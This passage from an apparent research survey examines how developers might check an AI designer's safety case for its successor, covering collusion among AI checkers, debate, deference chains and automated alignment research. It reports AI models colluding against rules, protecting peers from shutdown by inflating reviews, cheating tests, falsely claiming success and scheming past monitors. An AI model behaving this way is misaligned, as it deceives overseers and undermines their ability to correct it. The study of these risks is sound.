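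The system failed when dishonest agents worked together. A coalition of about half the agents could take over the juries that decided on punishments and expel honest agents. Juries that were independent, or made up of designated police agents, resisted takeover better.

Once the coalition makes up half of the group, larger juries no longer limit its control. Suppose the system draws each jury at random from a large group and decides by majority vote. If 30% of the agents belong to the coalition, it controls about 16% of juries of five, but only about 2% of juries of 25. If half of them belong to it, it controls half of all juries, whatever their size. Each honest agent it expels then increases its share, so it wins later votes more easily.

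If all the checkers were copies of a scheming designer, a coalition of half of them could form at once. Anderson warns in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that misalignment which arises during a task may occur in many copies of a model together, and that a group of agents may be unsafe even if each is safe alone. The 100 agents in the first study behaved differently from one another, but they had reacted to what they saw during the run. A goal acquired in training would be present in every copy from the start.

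### Checkers that go easy on each other

Models may also protect each other without a plan to cheat. Researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz tested seven leading models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that models acting as managers inflated other AI agents' performance reviews when a bad review might lead to the agent's shutdown. Dawn Song, who led the work, said that oversight breaks down if a monitor protects a peer by not reporting its failures. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) adds that some critics thought the results might reflect how the researchers built the experiment. A model reviewing a successor would be in a similar position, though, because it would probably know that its objections might lead developers to discard the successor.

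Two checkers can also agree to approve each other's work. In *Sticky Collusion* (2026), pairs of agents exchanged messages before submitting verdicts on each other's work. The rules required each agent to base its verdict on its partner's complete log. The researchers looked for pairs that promised to accept each other's work or agreed on a shared rule for accepting it. They also studied whether the collusion persisted after they removed the incentive for it or gave an agent a new partner. Developers can prevent the simplest version of this deal by never letting two models review each other.

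Adding more copies of a checker can make collusion more common. In *More than Independent* (2026), several copies of one model take the same four-question quiz at the same time. Each copy has the answers to two questions, and the rules forbid it to use other copies' answers. The answers are random numbers, so a copy that gives a correct answer it did not hold has almost certainly broken the rule. Across five models, the average rate of collusion rose as the number of copies increased from 2 to 128. The models were fairly small, with 4 to 32 billion weights, and nobody knows whether leading models would show the same pattern.

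*The Troy Moment* (2026) provides more encouraging evidence. It describes groups of agents that shared a message board while working on impossible software tasks. When one agent posted a diagnosis, the others usually checked the relevant code or test themselves before they agreed or changed course. In one group that mixed models from different companies, OpenAI's Sol found a contradiction in the task, Anthropic's Fable confirmed it independently, and Google's Gemini checked it again before closing the task. The researchers did not plant false claims on the message boards in these runs, so they did not test how well agents would resist a deceptive colleague.

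Developers can make collusion harder by separating the people or models that write, criticise and judge an argument. The judge's independence matters most, as the captured juries showed, so the judge should not be a copy of the designer or depend on the designer's other copies for information.

Barnes and Christiano suggest another measure, which applies the two-prover idea to debate. When a debater makes an ambiguous statement, the judge's side saves a copy of the debater at that point. The opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. Because the copy has no record of the later debate, it can't choose the meaning that has since become convenient. A dishonest debater must either settle every detail in advance, which gives the opponent a fixed account to attack, or risk contradicting itself. With perfect debaters, this extends the problems a judge can settle from PSPACE to NEXP.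 It does not solve obfuscated arguments, because two copies can give the same answer even when neither can locate the flaw.

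## What if no human can follow the argument?

Every method of checking so far leaves some judgements to people, such as whether a specification expresses what they meant, whether an objection is fair, or who is right about the last point in a debate. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that people will get some of these judgements wrong in systematic ways, and that AI is likely to make the errors harder to notice. An AI designer could then produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment without ever trying to deceive anyone.

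### How an honest designer can mislead

Bowkis and colleagues start from a plan that several researchers have proposed. Developers build AI agents that can do alignment research, and confirm that these agents are not scheming. The agents then help align the next generation and gather evidence about it. Each round ends with an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that the next generation is not scheming. If the estimate is high enough, that generation joins the alignment work and helps assess the one after it.

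The plan fails if the first agents are scheming and sabotage the research. It also fails if nobody finds a way to align the next generation, though the developers would then at least know they had failed. Bowkis and colleagues set both possibilities aside and focus on a third, in which the research contains errors nobody notices and developers release a misaligned system believing it is safe.

Such errors are most likely in *fuzzy tasks*, which have no clear test of success. Deciding what a research paper implies is a fuzzy task, whereas proving a theorem is a crisp one, because experts reliably agree on whether someone has done it. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise, such as recognising buses in photographs, which people do easily even though it is hard to specify what makes something look like a bus. The dangerous ones are *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*, where human judgement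 is also systematically flawed. Adding reviewers doesn't help much with these, because reviewers tend to make the same mistake.

Science has often recovered from shared mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, and physicists gave up the idea after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. The equivalent experiment for the claim that a successor will behave safely would be to put the successor where it could do serious harm and see whether it did. Developers can't safely do that, so they study substitutes, such as honesty tests or small models trained to misbehave. Someone then has to judge how far the results apply to the successor.

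Even work that looks crisp contains judgements of this sort. An agent that searches a model for bad behaviour must decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test, how to interpret what the model did, and what to report. For now people make most of the larger judgements, including how to combine the results, but under the plan they would gradually hand these over too.

### Ten papers with one hidden assumption

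A single result can lead to an error in the argument. Suppose an experiment shows that a certain kind of training stops a small model from lying, and the designer concludes that the same training will work on the successor. That conclusion may be false even if the experiment was flawless.

Combining individually sound results can also introduce errors. Bowkis and colleagues imagine that agents have written ten papers, each with evidence that the next generation is not scheming. The risk looks low if the papers are independent. But all ten may assume the same theory of how models behave, such as the persona selection model, roughly the idea that training selects one of the many characters a model has learned to imitate. If that theory is wrong, all ten may fail together.

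The difference can be large. Suppose developers begin by thinking there is a 20% chance that the successor is scheming. Each paper reports a test that an honest successor always passes and a scheming one passes half the time, and the successor passes all ten. If the tests are independent, a schemer would manage this with probability (1/2)^10, or about 0.001. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the successor is scheming is now:

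0.2 × 0.001 / (0.2 × 0.001 + 0.8) ≈ 1 in 4,000

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is false, and that a schemer would then pass every test. The probability that a schemer passes all ten becomes 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1, or about 0.101, and the chance that the successor is scheming is:

0.2 × 0.101 / (0.2 × 0.101 + 0.8) ≈ 1 in 40

The risk is a hundred times higher, even though no paper contains a reporting error. An eleventh paper based on the same theory would barely change the risk, while one with an equally good test that did not depend on the theory would halve it.

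Developers who knew about the shared theory could do this calculation themselves. It would be harder to account for an assumption that nobody has written down because the agents absorbed it in the same training and the human reviewers hold it too. Comparing the papers in pairs may not reveal it, since facts can be unrelated in pairs but linked as a group. For example, when two coins are tossed, the result of one doesn't help predict the other or whether the two match, but both results together determine whether they match. The links between papers can also change suddenly. If a new generation learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had assumed it couldn't would fail at the same time.

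### Why AI errors may be harder to spot

Human safety research has all these weaknesses too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect AI research to be worse.

The most important problem is optimisation pressure. Developers train models partly on human approval, which discourages the errors people notice but leaves the ones they don't. This can happen even if the model doesn't intend to mislead anyone.

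AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers don't think to look for them. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called `scheming_test.py`, which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Models can also recognise a text's author from subtle clues, so information could leak in ways a reviewer would never check.

Agents with the same weights and training data are likely to produce more closely correlated research than a community of people would. This is the best-supported reason, since language models from different companies already share many errors. The volume of AI research adds to the problem, because a larger body of evidence has more hidden links and leaves reviewers less time for each part.

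A safety argument for a very capable successor might depend on concepts that people don't have, or on patterns that the AI that designed it has learned from more data than anyone could read. People could not find an error in such an argument however long they looked.

Most of this is reasoning about what is likely to happen. Bowkis and colleagues claim only that reviewers could miss more errors in AI research than in human research, and they don't measure whether this happens. Their figures for AI models come from reports that the developers published in 2026. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These rates show that models sometimes pass off failed work as finished, but not that such work escapes notice, because the evaluators knew the tasks were impossible and could recognise any claim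 of success as false. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. They suggest a more direct test, in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team tries to find them with AI help.

The argument matters even if AI research turns out no worse than human research, because one undetected error in the final assessment could be enough to get an unsafe successor approved. It also weakens Leike's case for building an AI that only matches people at alignment research. That case relies on people being able to read the AI's work, but they could read it and still misjudge what it implies.

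### Mathematics as a test case

Mathematicians now accept some results that very few people understand, so developers might seem able to do the same. In autumn 2026, OpenAI gave a committee of five physicists a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. Lausson (2026), in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*, reported that the committee hoped to release the Lean version first, while 1,147 pages would come later.

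The committee could know the proof was valid without following every step, because Lean had checked it. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explain in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the hard question was whether OpenAI had proved the theorem it announced. They therefore compared the formal definitions and problem statements with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and found that the theorem OpenAI first offered was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

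Other experts now give AI proofs the benefit of the doubt. Henry Yuen proved a partial result about a problem in quantum information in 2016. When OpenAI produced a full solution, he wrote in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that he presumed it was correct and that there was supposedly a Lean version.

That presumption is safe only if someone has read the formal statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false because it does not exclude zero (0³ + 0³ = 0³). Of 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that all the code did.

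Statements can also be too long to check quickly. The company Axiom has a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and in mid-November Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the ones for the 26 exceptional groups. According to the post, the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This makes sense for a classification, because if one definition described the wrong group, a real group would probably be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. Safety specifications lack this protection, because leaving out a prohibition makes a specification easier to satisfy. A successful proof is therefore no evidence that the developers wrote down everything they meant.

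Some mathematicians object to accepting results in this way. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), a declaration by 25 Fields Medal winners, argues that solving problems is only a "tool and proxy" for understanding, and that mass-producing verdicts of true or false could damage the field. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replies in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that the human proof of the classification was already more than any one person could absorb. He expects groups of mathematicians to work out what AI proofs mean, as they have done with human ones.

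In mathematics, a valid proof establishes its theorem even if nobody understands it. Developers still need to understand a safety argument so that they can notice when the designer has answered the wrong question. The physicists spotted the weak theorem because they knew what Yang–Mills theory was supposed to be. Nobody knows that much about how a system more capable than people would behave. A successor might also do harm before anyone finds a mistake in its safety argument, and withdrawing the argument, as mathematicians withdraw a flawed paper, would not undo the harm.

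Acceptance without understanding works when people can read a short statement and a machine can check the rest. Only some parts of a safety argument are like that:

| Part of the argument | Is there a clear statement? | Can a machine check it? |
|---|---|---|
| The software never writes outside P | Yes | Yes, with a proof checker |
| The delivered data and code produced these weights | Yes | Yes, if the training run can be repeated exactly |
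| Nothing in the data plants hidden behaviour | Only roughly | No |
| An experiment on a small model applies to the successor | No | No |
| The successor will not deceive its operators | No | No |
| All the evidence together makes the risk low | Yes, as a probability | Only the arithmetic |

### Splitting the argument into parts

If the whole argument is too hard to judge, developers can ask people to judge smaller parts of it and then combine the answers. Debate does this by narrowing a dispute to a single point.

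Bowkis and colleagues raise two problems. The first is that some of the parts will still be fuzzy questions, such as how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model is to whether the successor is scheming. If a judge gets that wrong, every assessment that cites the experiment may be wrong too. The second is putting the parts back together. This is simple for a deductive argument, because its conclusion is true if every step is right. But a safety assessment combines probabilities that depend on each other in complicated ways, as with the ten papers, and existing methods don't handle this well.

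Safety engineers can draw a *Bayesian network*, a diagram that records which pieces of evidence depend on which assumptions and how strongly. Such a diagram would have corrected the 1 in 4,000 estimate, but only if someone had already noticed the shared theory.

Splitting also takes a lot of expert time, since one large question may become hundreds of small ones. It is still worthwhile if people judge the parts more reliably than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues don't think anyone knows yet how often this is true in alignment research. They suggest testing the method on questions that specialists can answer and other people can't. If splitting helps non-specialists reach the specialists' answers, it might also help people check a more capable AI.

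Another approach is to train the designer on easier tasks and hope that the skill carries over to harder ones. For example, developers could train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, then ask it to invent a better test. But to find out whether the training had worked, they would have to judge the new test, which is the task they found too hard.

### Training models to write checkable arguments

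Developers could also train the designer to write arguments that a weaker reader can check. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems. A large model, the *prover*, wrote solutions, and a smaller one, the *verifier*, judged whether they were correct.

In each round of training, the researchers first trained the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, then trained the prover in two roles. It earned rewards in the "helpful" role for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that did so. The verifier learned from the sneaky solutions in the next round and became harder to fool.

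The researchers also asked people to check solutions under time pressure. As training went on, people became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions, even though only the small verifier was used in training. This suggests that a weak model can stand in for human readers. But people became less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's solutions. That supports the worry about optimisation pressure, since people also missed flaws that were selected to get past a model. However, the researchers had told this prover to deceive.

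The method reduces accuracy. Kim and Lee (2026) report in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* that the checkable prover solved about 60% of the problems, while a model trained only to get the right answer solved 80%. People found the second model's solutions hard to evaluate. A company that wanted checkable work would therefore have to accept a less capable AI to design the successor.

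Kim and Lee avoided this loss by training one model only to solve problems and another, the *translator*, to rewrite each solution to be easier to check without changing its answer. The translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the solver's. Their version of the original method was right 22.3% of the time, perhaps partly because it did not let the prover reason before writing its proof. The models were small, the problems were again school mathematics, and Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

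A translated argument may not reflect how the designer reached its conclusion. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish legibility, which lets a reader check whether a solution is correct, from explainability, which describes the model's actual reasoning. Legibility is enough for a mathematics problem, where a correct solution is correct however the model found it, but not when the reader has to rely on the designer's judgement, for instance that an experiment is relevant, because the stated reason might not be the real one.

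The biggest obstacle to using this method on safety arguments is that the training needs arguments already marked as right or wrong, and nobody has a collection of these about highly capable successors. Developers could train on arguments about weaker models with planted flaws, but they would have to judge whether the results carried over. The verifier also learns to resist only the tricks its training partner finds, and a more capable designer may find others.

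People make mistakes even with a good procedure. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that most work on verifying models either uses verification for training or assumes that the checker applies the test correctly. It instead models a person who can err, and does not assume that rounds of questioning are independent. Repeated rounds worked with the coloured balls because each had a fresh coin toss. The paper's model is more realistic because a reviewer who misunderstands one of the designer's concepts will probably misunderstand it in every round.

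### Condensing the evidence

Fewer pieces of evidence would be easier to combine. Ideally, one experiment would settle whether the successor is scheming, but nobody knows of one. An agent could pick the most important papers from a large collection, but developers would then have to trust its choice.

Bowkis and colleagues propose *compactification*, in which an agent regularly produces a few new pieces of research that capture what a large body of work has found. A separate agent reads only the new pieces and tries to predict the conclusions of the original papers. More accurate predictions earn a higher score, and developers could train agents to raise that score. People would then have a small amount of research to examine closely.

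Nobody has yet shown that this works. The score rewards agreement with the original papers, whether or not they were right. If ten papers share a false theory, a perfect summary of them would include it. The score also depends on what another agent can understand, so a high score doesn't guarantee that people can follow the result.

Developers could reduce the first problem by asking for experiments whose results would differ if a shared assumption were false. For the ten papers, that would mean a test that did not depend on the theory of personas. This takes more work than summarising existing papers, because someone has to identify the assumption and run new experiments. But one such test could be more useful than many more papers of the same kind.

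### Taking smaller steps

The bootstrapping plan relies on a small gap in capability between one generation and the next. If the gap is small enough, the current agents may be able to do the extra research needed to align the next generation. A small gap also makes evidence from the older system more likely to apply to the newer one.

Smaller steps require more assessments, and each could be wrong. Suppose the assessment for one large step has a 20% chance of missing a fatal flaw. Replacing that step with ten smaller ones lowers the total risk only if each new assessment has less than about a 2.2% chance of missing such a flaw, since 1 − 0.978^10 is about 20%. It seems plausible that small steps are that much easier to assess, but nobody has shown it.

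Developers also can't precisely control how much more capable each successor will be, because they discover many of a system's capabilities only after training it. They could test the system repeatedly during training and stop early if it had improved too much. Smaller steps require more generations, and each one takes time and computing power, so a company that takes small steps could fall behind one that takes larger steps.

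The more basic objection is that people don't improve along with the agents. Each generation may be only slightly more capable than the one that assessed it, yet after ten generations the system could be far beyond any human reviewer. If agents also start choosing how to measure alignment, a flaw in one of their measures could affect all later research that relies on it. Small steps are therefore most useful while people can still check the work themselves, because they give people more chances to find mistakes before the arguments become too hard to follow.

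### Refusing what nobody can explain

Developers could refuse any design that the AI can't explain to them. Applied strictly, this rule would exclude every large neural network, including the AI itself, because nobody can fully explain how such a network produces its behaviour. The same standard would also exclude the 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which people have good reason to accept.

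Under a more practical rule, developers would reject the design if the safety claim depended on any step that a machine could not check and people could not understand. The rule would allow a long formal proof as long as people understood what it proved, but it would exclude an argument that the successor was honest because of a property people had no concept of.

Whether reviewers feel they understand an explanation is a poor test of it, because training on human approval can produce explanations that only feel clear. A better test is to have reviewers use the explanation to predict what the successor will do in situations the designer has not seen. If they predict no better than reviewers without the explanation, it has not helped them understand the successor. This test covers only situations that developers can safely create, so an explanation could pass it and still be wrong about how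 the successor would behave if it had a real opportunity to do harm.

Requiring safety arguments that humans can understand might mean giving up the most capable successors altogether, and a competitor without such a rule could build them anyway. Kirchner and colleagues illustrate the tradeoff with a sorting program. A very capable AI might write code that is fast but almost unreadable, and insisting on readable code would give up some of that speed.

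Kirchner and colleagues also write that correctness matters more than understanding when the stakes are high. A design may be safe even if nobody can explain it, and a clear explanation doesn't rule out a subtle flaw. But developers can act on correctness only if they can establish it, and for the conduct claim they have no mechanical check to replace understanding. If they refused designs they couldn't understand, they would reject some safe ones and never find out which.

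## When can developers rely on the designer instead of checking its argument?

Developers who can't judge the designer's argument may still be able to judge whether the designer is trustworthy. Most patients accept a diagnosis without reading the research behind it, because they have reasons to trust the doctor. Developers who defer to the designer would accept its safety claim on the same basis.

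### Judging the work or its author

Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it. A reader could evaluate a string theory textbook by working through its claims, which examines the output, or by looking at the reputations of the professors who wrote it and at how other physicists reviewed it, which examines the process. Proof checkers, re-derivation and cross-examination mostly examine the output, whereas developers who defer to the designer rely on the process.

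Most real evaluations combine trust in the designer with a check of its argument. Carlsmith imagines a detective who believes a detailed, consistent alibi partly because the suspect probably couldn't have invented it. The same alibi from a superintelligence would be weak evidence. A manager's code review may catch innocent bugs but miss deliberately hidden ones. The manager can still rely on the review if there is separate evidence that the programmer isn't hiding anything. Evidence that a designer isn't scheming would therefore make a clean result from any other check more informative.

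For an AI, process evidence has to show that good behaviour on work people can check carries over to work they can't. Suppose people can grade physics problems at levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. They can train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2 to get some idea of how it will do on level 3. Tools that read a model's internal activity could add evidence about what it is trying to do. But a scheming model could deliberately do well on level 2 and badly on level 3.

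### Competent enough and trustworthy enough

Clymer argues in *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* that developers should defer to AI advisers that reach better conclusions than people would. For developers to defer to the designer, it must be at least as competent as the people it replaces in every skill the task needs. It must also be at least as trustworthy, which means it will stay as safe as it looked in tests until the task is finished.

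Both conditions compare the designer with people, who also make mistakes and leak secrets. Suppose developers working alone would catch 70% of dangerous successors. An honest designer would catch 95%, and a scheming one would approve them all. If the probability that the designer is scheming is s, deference catches this share:

0.95 × (1 − s)

Deference catches more than 70% of dangerous successors as long as s is below about 26%. If s is 10%, deference misses 14.5% of them, about half as many as people would miss. Deference is then the better of the two options, but it could still be far too dangerous, and developers might do better to build no successor.

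The calculation also assumes developers know s. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) points out that existing theories of when to defer to an expert assume the expert shares one's values. It also notes that researchers have studied how to improve alignment more than they have studied when imperfect alignment is good enough for delegation.

Competence is the easier condition to test. Developers can question the designer as they would a job applicant and watch how it performs in everyday work. To test it on a long project, they could train a version with all safety research from 2024 and 2025 left out of its training data, then ask it to continue the research from there. If it found many of the same results much faster than people did, that would be good evidence of research ability. Such tests would be expensive, so developers could run only a few. Redwood Research's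 *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* suggests a variation using unpublished conceptual research from groups such as MIRI.

A scheming designer could pass all of these tests, so developers need other evidence of trustworthiness. They could try to show that the designer isn't faking good behaviour and that its copies would notice and fix problems in each other. They could have models constantly test one another, so that a problem would go unnoticed only if several failed at about the same time. They could also read samples of the designer's research logs, looking for objections it had missed, until more human work seemed unlikely to change the conclusion. To check whether this review works, developers could plant sabotage in the logs and see whether reviewers found it.

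Redwood Research sets out more demanding conditions. The AI must not be scheming, and it must let people correct it and shut it down. It must also make a real effort on confusing, open-ended questions whose answers nobody can check, and show good judgement where feedback is rare. It might have to keep this up for months across hundreds of thousands of copies, each working at perhaps 50 times human speed. Redwood Research considers the standard of top human safety experts a reasonable target, but says nobody really knows what level is enough.

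It also advises developers to defer to a system only slightly more capable than the task requires, because more capable systems are harder to oversee and more likely to scheme. On this view, the first designer developers defer to should be one whose work they can still partly check.

Companies may start to defer before they have shown that either condition holds. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, describe a gradual transfer of research work to AI agents that will eventually include safety assessments and deployment decisions. If agents finish 10,000 research tasks a day and one person has to approve them all in an eight-hour shift, that person has less than three seconds for each task. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that if a company records only whether the reviewer accepted or rejected the work, nobody can later tell whether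 the reviewer actually checked it.

### Twenty handovers

If developers defer to a designer, it may hand the same responsibility to its successor, which may hand it on again. Suppose each handover has a 98% chance of producing a system as trustworthy as the one before. If the risks are independent and nobody repairs a failure, the probability that the system is still trustworthy after 20 handovers is:

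0.98^20 ≈ 0.67

To keep this at 90%, each handover would have to succeed about 99.5% of the time.

Defenders of deference hope that if the first system is aligned, wise and competent enough, it will make its successor more so, and that each later system will do the same for the next. Redwood Research calls this the "Basin of Good Deference". The first system then wouldn't have to be perfect, because its successors would correct its flaws. The table shows how much such correction could matter, starting from the same 2% risk.

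| What happens to the risk | Chance of a trustworthy system after 5 handovers | After 20 handovers |
|---|---|---|
| It stays at 2%, and nobody repairs failures | 90% | 67% |
| It stays at 2%, but each later handover has a 50% chance of repairing a failure | 96% | 96% |
| It halves with each handover | 96% | 96% |
| It grows by a tenth with each handover | 88% | 30% |

Whether a failure gets repaired depends partly on the system that has failed. A designer with poor judgement might welcome a correction, but a schemer would try to avoid one. Suppose one failure in ten produces a schemer, and nobody ever repairs those failures. The 96% in the second row then falls to about 93% after 20 handovers and 79% after 100.

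There is little direct evidence about which row is closest to the truth. Redwood Research guesses that the chance of success is above 90%, given a good start and about a month's lead over outside dangers such as rival AI projects. It is fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but acknowledges that it might be very hard for the first system to reach it. Safety work might also take far more effort than improving capabilities, in which case the system would not have enough time.

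One experiment suggests that safety does not persist automatically. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that aligned models became misaligned after repeated training on their own safe outputs. The first model had not appeared unsafe, and the paper offers only an initial hypothesis about the cause. Self-distillation does not itself include a search for such drift, so the experiment shows what can happen without repair, but not whether repair would work. *SAHOO* (2026) proposes adding that search to self-improving systems. It measures drift in each cycle, penalises changes that break safety constraints and blocks a return to earlier harmful behaviour. The researchers tested this method on three kinds of benchmark task, not on a chain of increasingly capable designers.

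### Can flawed teachers train a better judge?

Yudkowsky's and Wentworth's doubts about whether people can judge alignment research also apply to training. Clymer sums up their concern as "garbage-in, garbage-out", meaning that an AI trained on flawed judgements will learn to repeat the flaws convincingly.

Clymer replies that people can reward good reasoning without knowing the right answers. They could grade how an AI responds to new evidence and whether it identifies the important uncertainties, using questions on which the graders have no strong opinions, such as how student loan policies will affect university enrolment. They could also train several advisers under slightly different conditions and have them debate. They could test whether the training worked by withholding everything written after 2020 and seeing whether the advisers can forecast later events and rediscover major results.

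This is a good answer to the worry that an AI can only repeat its teachers' opinions, but it doesn't show that the AI will report what it finds. Clymer accepts that the plan fails if the AI is seriously misaligned, for example if its goal is to win human approval.

A commenter on Clymer's essay argues that an AI need not be either earnest or scheming. It might not know what it wants, or its goals might change with its surroundings. Clymer answers that people have similar flaws, and that human institutions often improve over time anyway. The commenter replies that most groups of people would eventually abandon a task that takes as long as solving alignment, and that AI systems could change in ways nobody has seen in people. An AI could also do harm because it lacks skill. For example, a kind and honest musician put in charge of an economy might ruin it.

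Critics also ask what developers would do if they caught a model planning to deceive them, since training it to stop might only teach it to hide its plans better. Defenders suggest discarding the model and training a new one in a different way. Suppose half of all new models are schemers and a detector catches 80% of them, with no false alarms. Of every 100 models, 50 honest ones and 10 schemers would pass, so schemers would make up about 17% of the models that pass, down from 50% of all new models. But if developers keep changing their methods until the detector finds nothing, they may settle on a method that produces schemers the detector can't catch.

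### When automation leaves the hard part to people

Developers might prefer to trust experiments rather than the designer. They could let AI agents invent a way to train a safe successor and accept any method that passes a fixed set of tests. Some safety researchers argue that this plan saves less human work than it seems to.

To rely on the tests, developers need a reason to believe that any method that passes them is safe, including methods nobody has thought of yet. That reason has to account for how hard the agents search for something that passes, so it is an argument about the whole arrangement of agents, tests and acceptance rules. People have to write and defend that argument, which makes the automated plan a human-written one that needs as much scrutiny as any other.

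The researchers who make this argument don't think the collapse is necessarily bad, since the agents could still speed up the work. They suggest that developers look for a simpler arrangement. For example, developers could train one model only to rewrite conversations so that another model misbehaves, instead of letting an agent design any experiment. It would be easier to work out what such a test could miss.

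Developers could avoid the collapse by checking the agents' reasoning as well as their results, but then they would again have to judge arguments they might not follow. Deference also avoids the need to judge those arguments. However, the objection still applies to the evidence for deference, because developers have to explain why a designer that passed their tests will behave well on a task unlike any in those tests.

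A commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggests that alignment research may be harder to automate than capabilities research. Companies can ultimately measure capabilities by results such as revenue, and they can recover from failures. Alignment depends on human judgement that may be wrong, and a failure may be permanent.

### Testing a designer that may recognise the test

A trial run would be the most realistic test. Suppose developers plan to leave the designer in charge for three months, and it works 50 times as fast as people. A trial one-fifth as long would last 18 days and cover about two and a half years of human work. But Redwood Research points out that people might need many months or years to check the results. The trial also couldn't include the most dangerous tasks, such as building a more capable AI.

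Redwood Research proposes studying how behaviour changes as tests get harder. Developers could train models with weaker supervision, then use better supervision to see how much bad behaviour they had missed. If the results barely depended on the quality of supervision, they would have some reason to trust the designer on work that nobody could supervise. Developers could also give a model an easy opportunity to cheat, or build a convincing fake world around it and see whether its behaviour changed.

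These tests can reveal many kinds of misalignment, but Redwood Research mostly assumes that developers have already ruled out scheming and changes in behavior caused by a model knowing it is being tested. A model can also do worse safety research than it is capable of without anyone noticing.

### What automated alignment researchers have achieved

So far, the best evidence that AI can produce useful safety methods comes from work with clear measures of success. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 study from Anthropic's fellows programme, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task measures success).

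For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, trying to improve a small open model with 2 to 7 billion weights. Each agent proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. A separate Claude monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on test questions. The agent then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored it.

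A method's score was the share of the possible improvement it achieved. For example, a method that raised a model's benchmark result from 0.6 to 0.9 out of 1 scored 75%. Chen and colleagues combined the results of three to five benchmarks so that failing to improve on any one of them made the total zero. They also kept one benchmark hidden from the agents and used Petri, a tool in which one model invents situations meant to make another misbehave.

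Chen and colleagues report that the best methods closed much of the gap for some failures and less for others, ranging from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking, with 82% for deception. The leading method improved the hidden benchmark score for all ten failures. Methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large and reduced bad behaviour in almost all the Petri tests.

The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favoured the agents, because people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. Starting agents with a human idea made no clear difference.

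Another experiment was closer to a designer working on its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had received only part of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on a Petri test covering all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. This is encouraging evidence about one small step up in capability, but it does not show that the result would hold over many steps, or even after extensive further training on other tasks.

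Developers can have some confidence in these methods without trusting the agents that found them, because the agents could not see the test questions or grade their own work. Those restrictions were useful, since Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). Most of the cheating was resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score, and none of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating. But the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so the low rate is weak evidence about a scheming designer.

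The methods may also have had harmful side effects that the study was too small to detect. The check on general abilities could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 percentage points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, and in five of them by 9.5 to 12 points.

The more basic limit is that the agents need something to measure. When they worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests, so the researchers used several for each failure. No benchmarks exist for failures that nobody has thought of, or that are too minor in today's models for anyone to have studied. Chen and colleagues warn that such failures could become dangerous in more capable successors. Other failures might appear only after days of independent work, so a 30-minute training run and a short test would miss them. Reducing one failure can also make another worse, and the agents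 will have no reason to avoid this if nobody measures the second.

Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine the best ones. Developers can then rely on AI for the search without relying on its judgement about what is safe. However, if the successor is much more capable, developers may not know which failures to measure. They could ask the designer, but a scheming designer could leave out the failure it was counting on.

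## What do developers and outside reviewers check today?

People still direct the building of new models, but companies already have to decide when a model is safe enough to help build the next one. Their rules for that decision are the closest thing today to a method for checking an AI's argument that the successor it designed is safe.

### OpenAI's three stages

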